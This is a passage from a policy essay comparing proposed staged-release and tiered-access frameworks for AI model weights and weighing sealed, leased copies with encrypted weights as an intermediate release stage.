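| Toh and Jain | Tier 1 for learning, Tier 2 for research and development, Tier 3 for the most capable systems | Upper Tier 2, or Tier 3 with recorded use and short leases |
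| Tse and colleagues | Green for full release, yellow for restricted or staged release, red for suspension | Yellow |
| Thinking Machines | Stages from limited API access to open weights, with hosted fine-tuning in between | Between hosted fine-tuning and open weights |
| *Beyond the Binary* | Verified downloads or sandboxes for models too risky to release openly | As protection for the verified downloads |

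Toh and Jain want regulators or an independent standards body to assign the tiers. They rate a system's capability, autonomy, domain and intended use, and the highest rating decides its tier. A moderately capable model could therefore be placed in Tier 3 if it can act for long periods without supervision. They oppose public downloads of Tier 3 models. A sealed copy for a vetted hospital might meet that condition, but Tier 3 also requires full records of use, which an offline copy could not send to the developer. Toh and Jain admit that restricting access concentrates capability in fewer hands.

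Thinking Machines would leave more of the decision to developers, and says they should choose the most open option that the evidence supports. It would give defenders early access and let vetted safety researchers study the model's internals. It argues that researchers discovered how easily people can remove a model's refusals only because they could examine open weights. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggests a similar progression, from research papers to an API to the weights.

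*Beyond the Binary* compares verified downloads with the UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access to sensitive medical data. It recommends verified downloads for models that exceed safety thresholds but offer clear scientific benefits. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind it, also suggests that some weights might one day be available only to verified users for approved purposes. A lock could help enforce that limit after the download, at least against careless users.

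In a framework from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse and colleagues describe the staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 model. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then offered wider access and an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A sealed stage before publication would have let selected customers run the model on their own machines while Z.AI could still refuse to renew their leases.

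Tse and colleagues say that encrypted weights and GPU-managed keys are promising, but that nobody has demonstrated them at the scale of leading models. Google's sealed Gemini servers suggest that companies can deliver commercial models this way, though the hardware may not withstand an attack by its owner.

A sealed stage would be a trial that the developer could end by refusing renewals or open to everyone by publishing the key. But if one recipient extracted and posted the weights, the trial would become a full release before the developer was ready. A sealed stage therefore suits a model the developer expects to publish eventually, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, better than one it considers too dangerous ever to publish.
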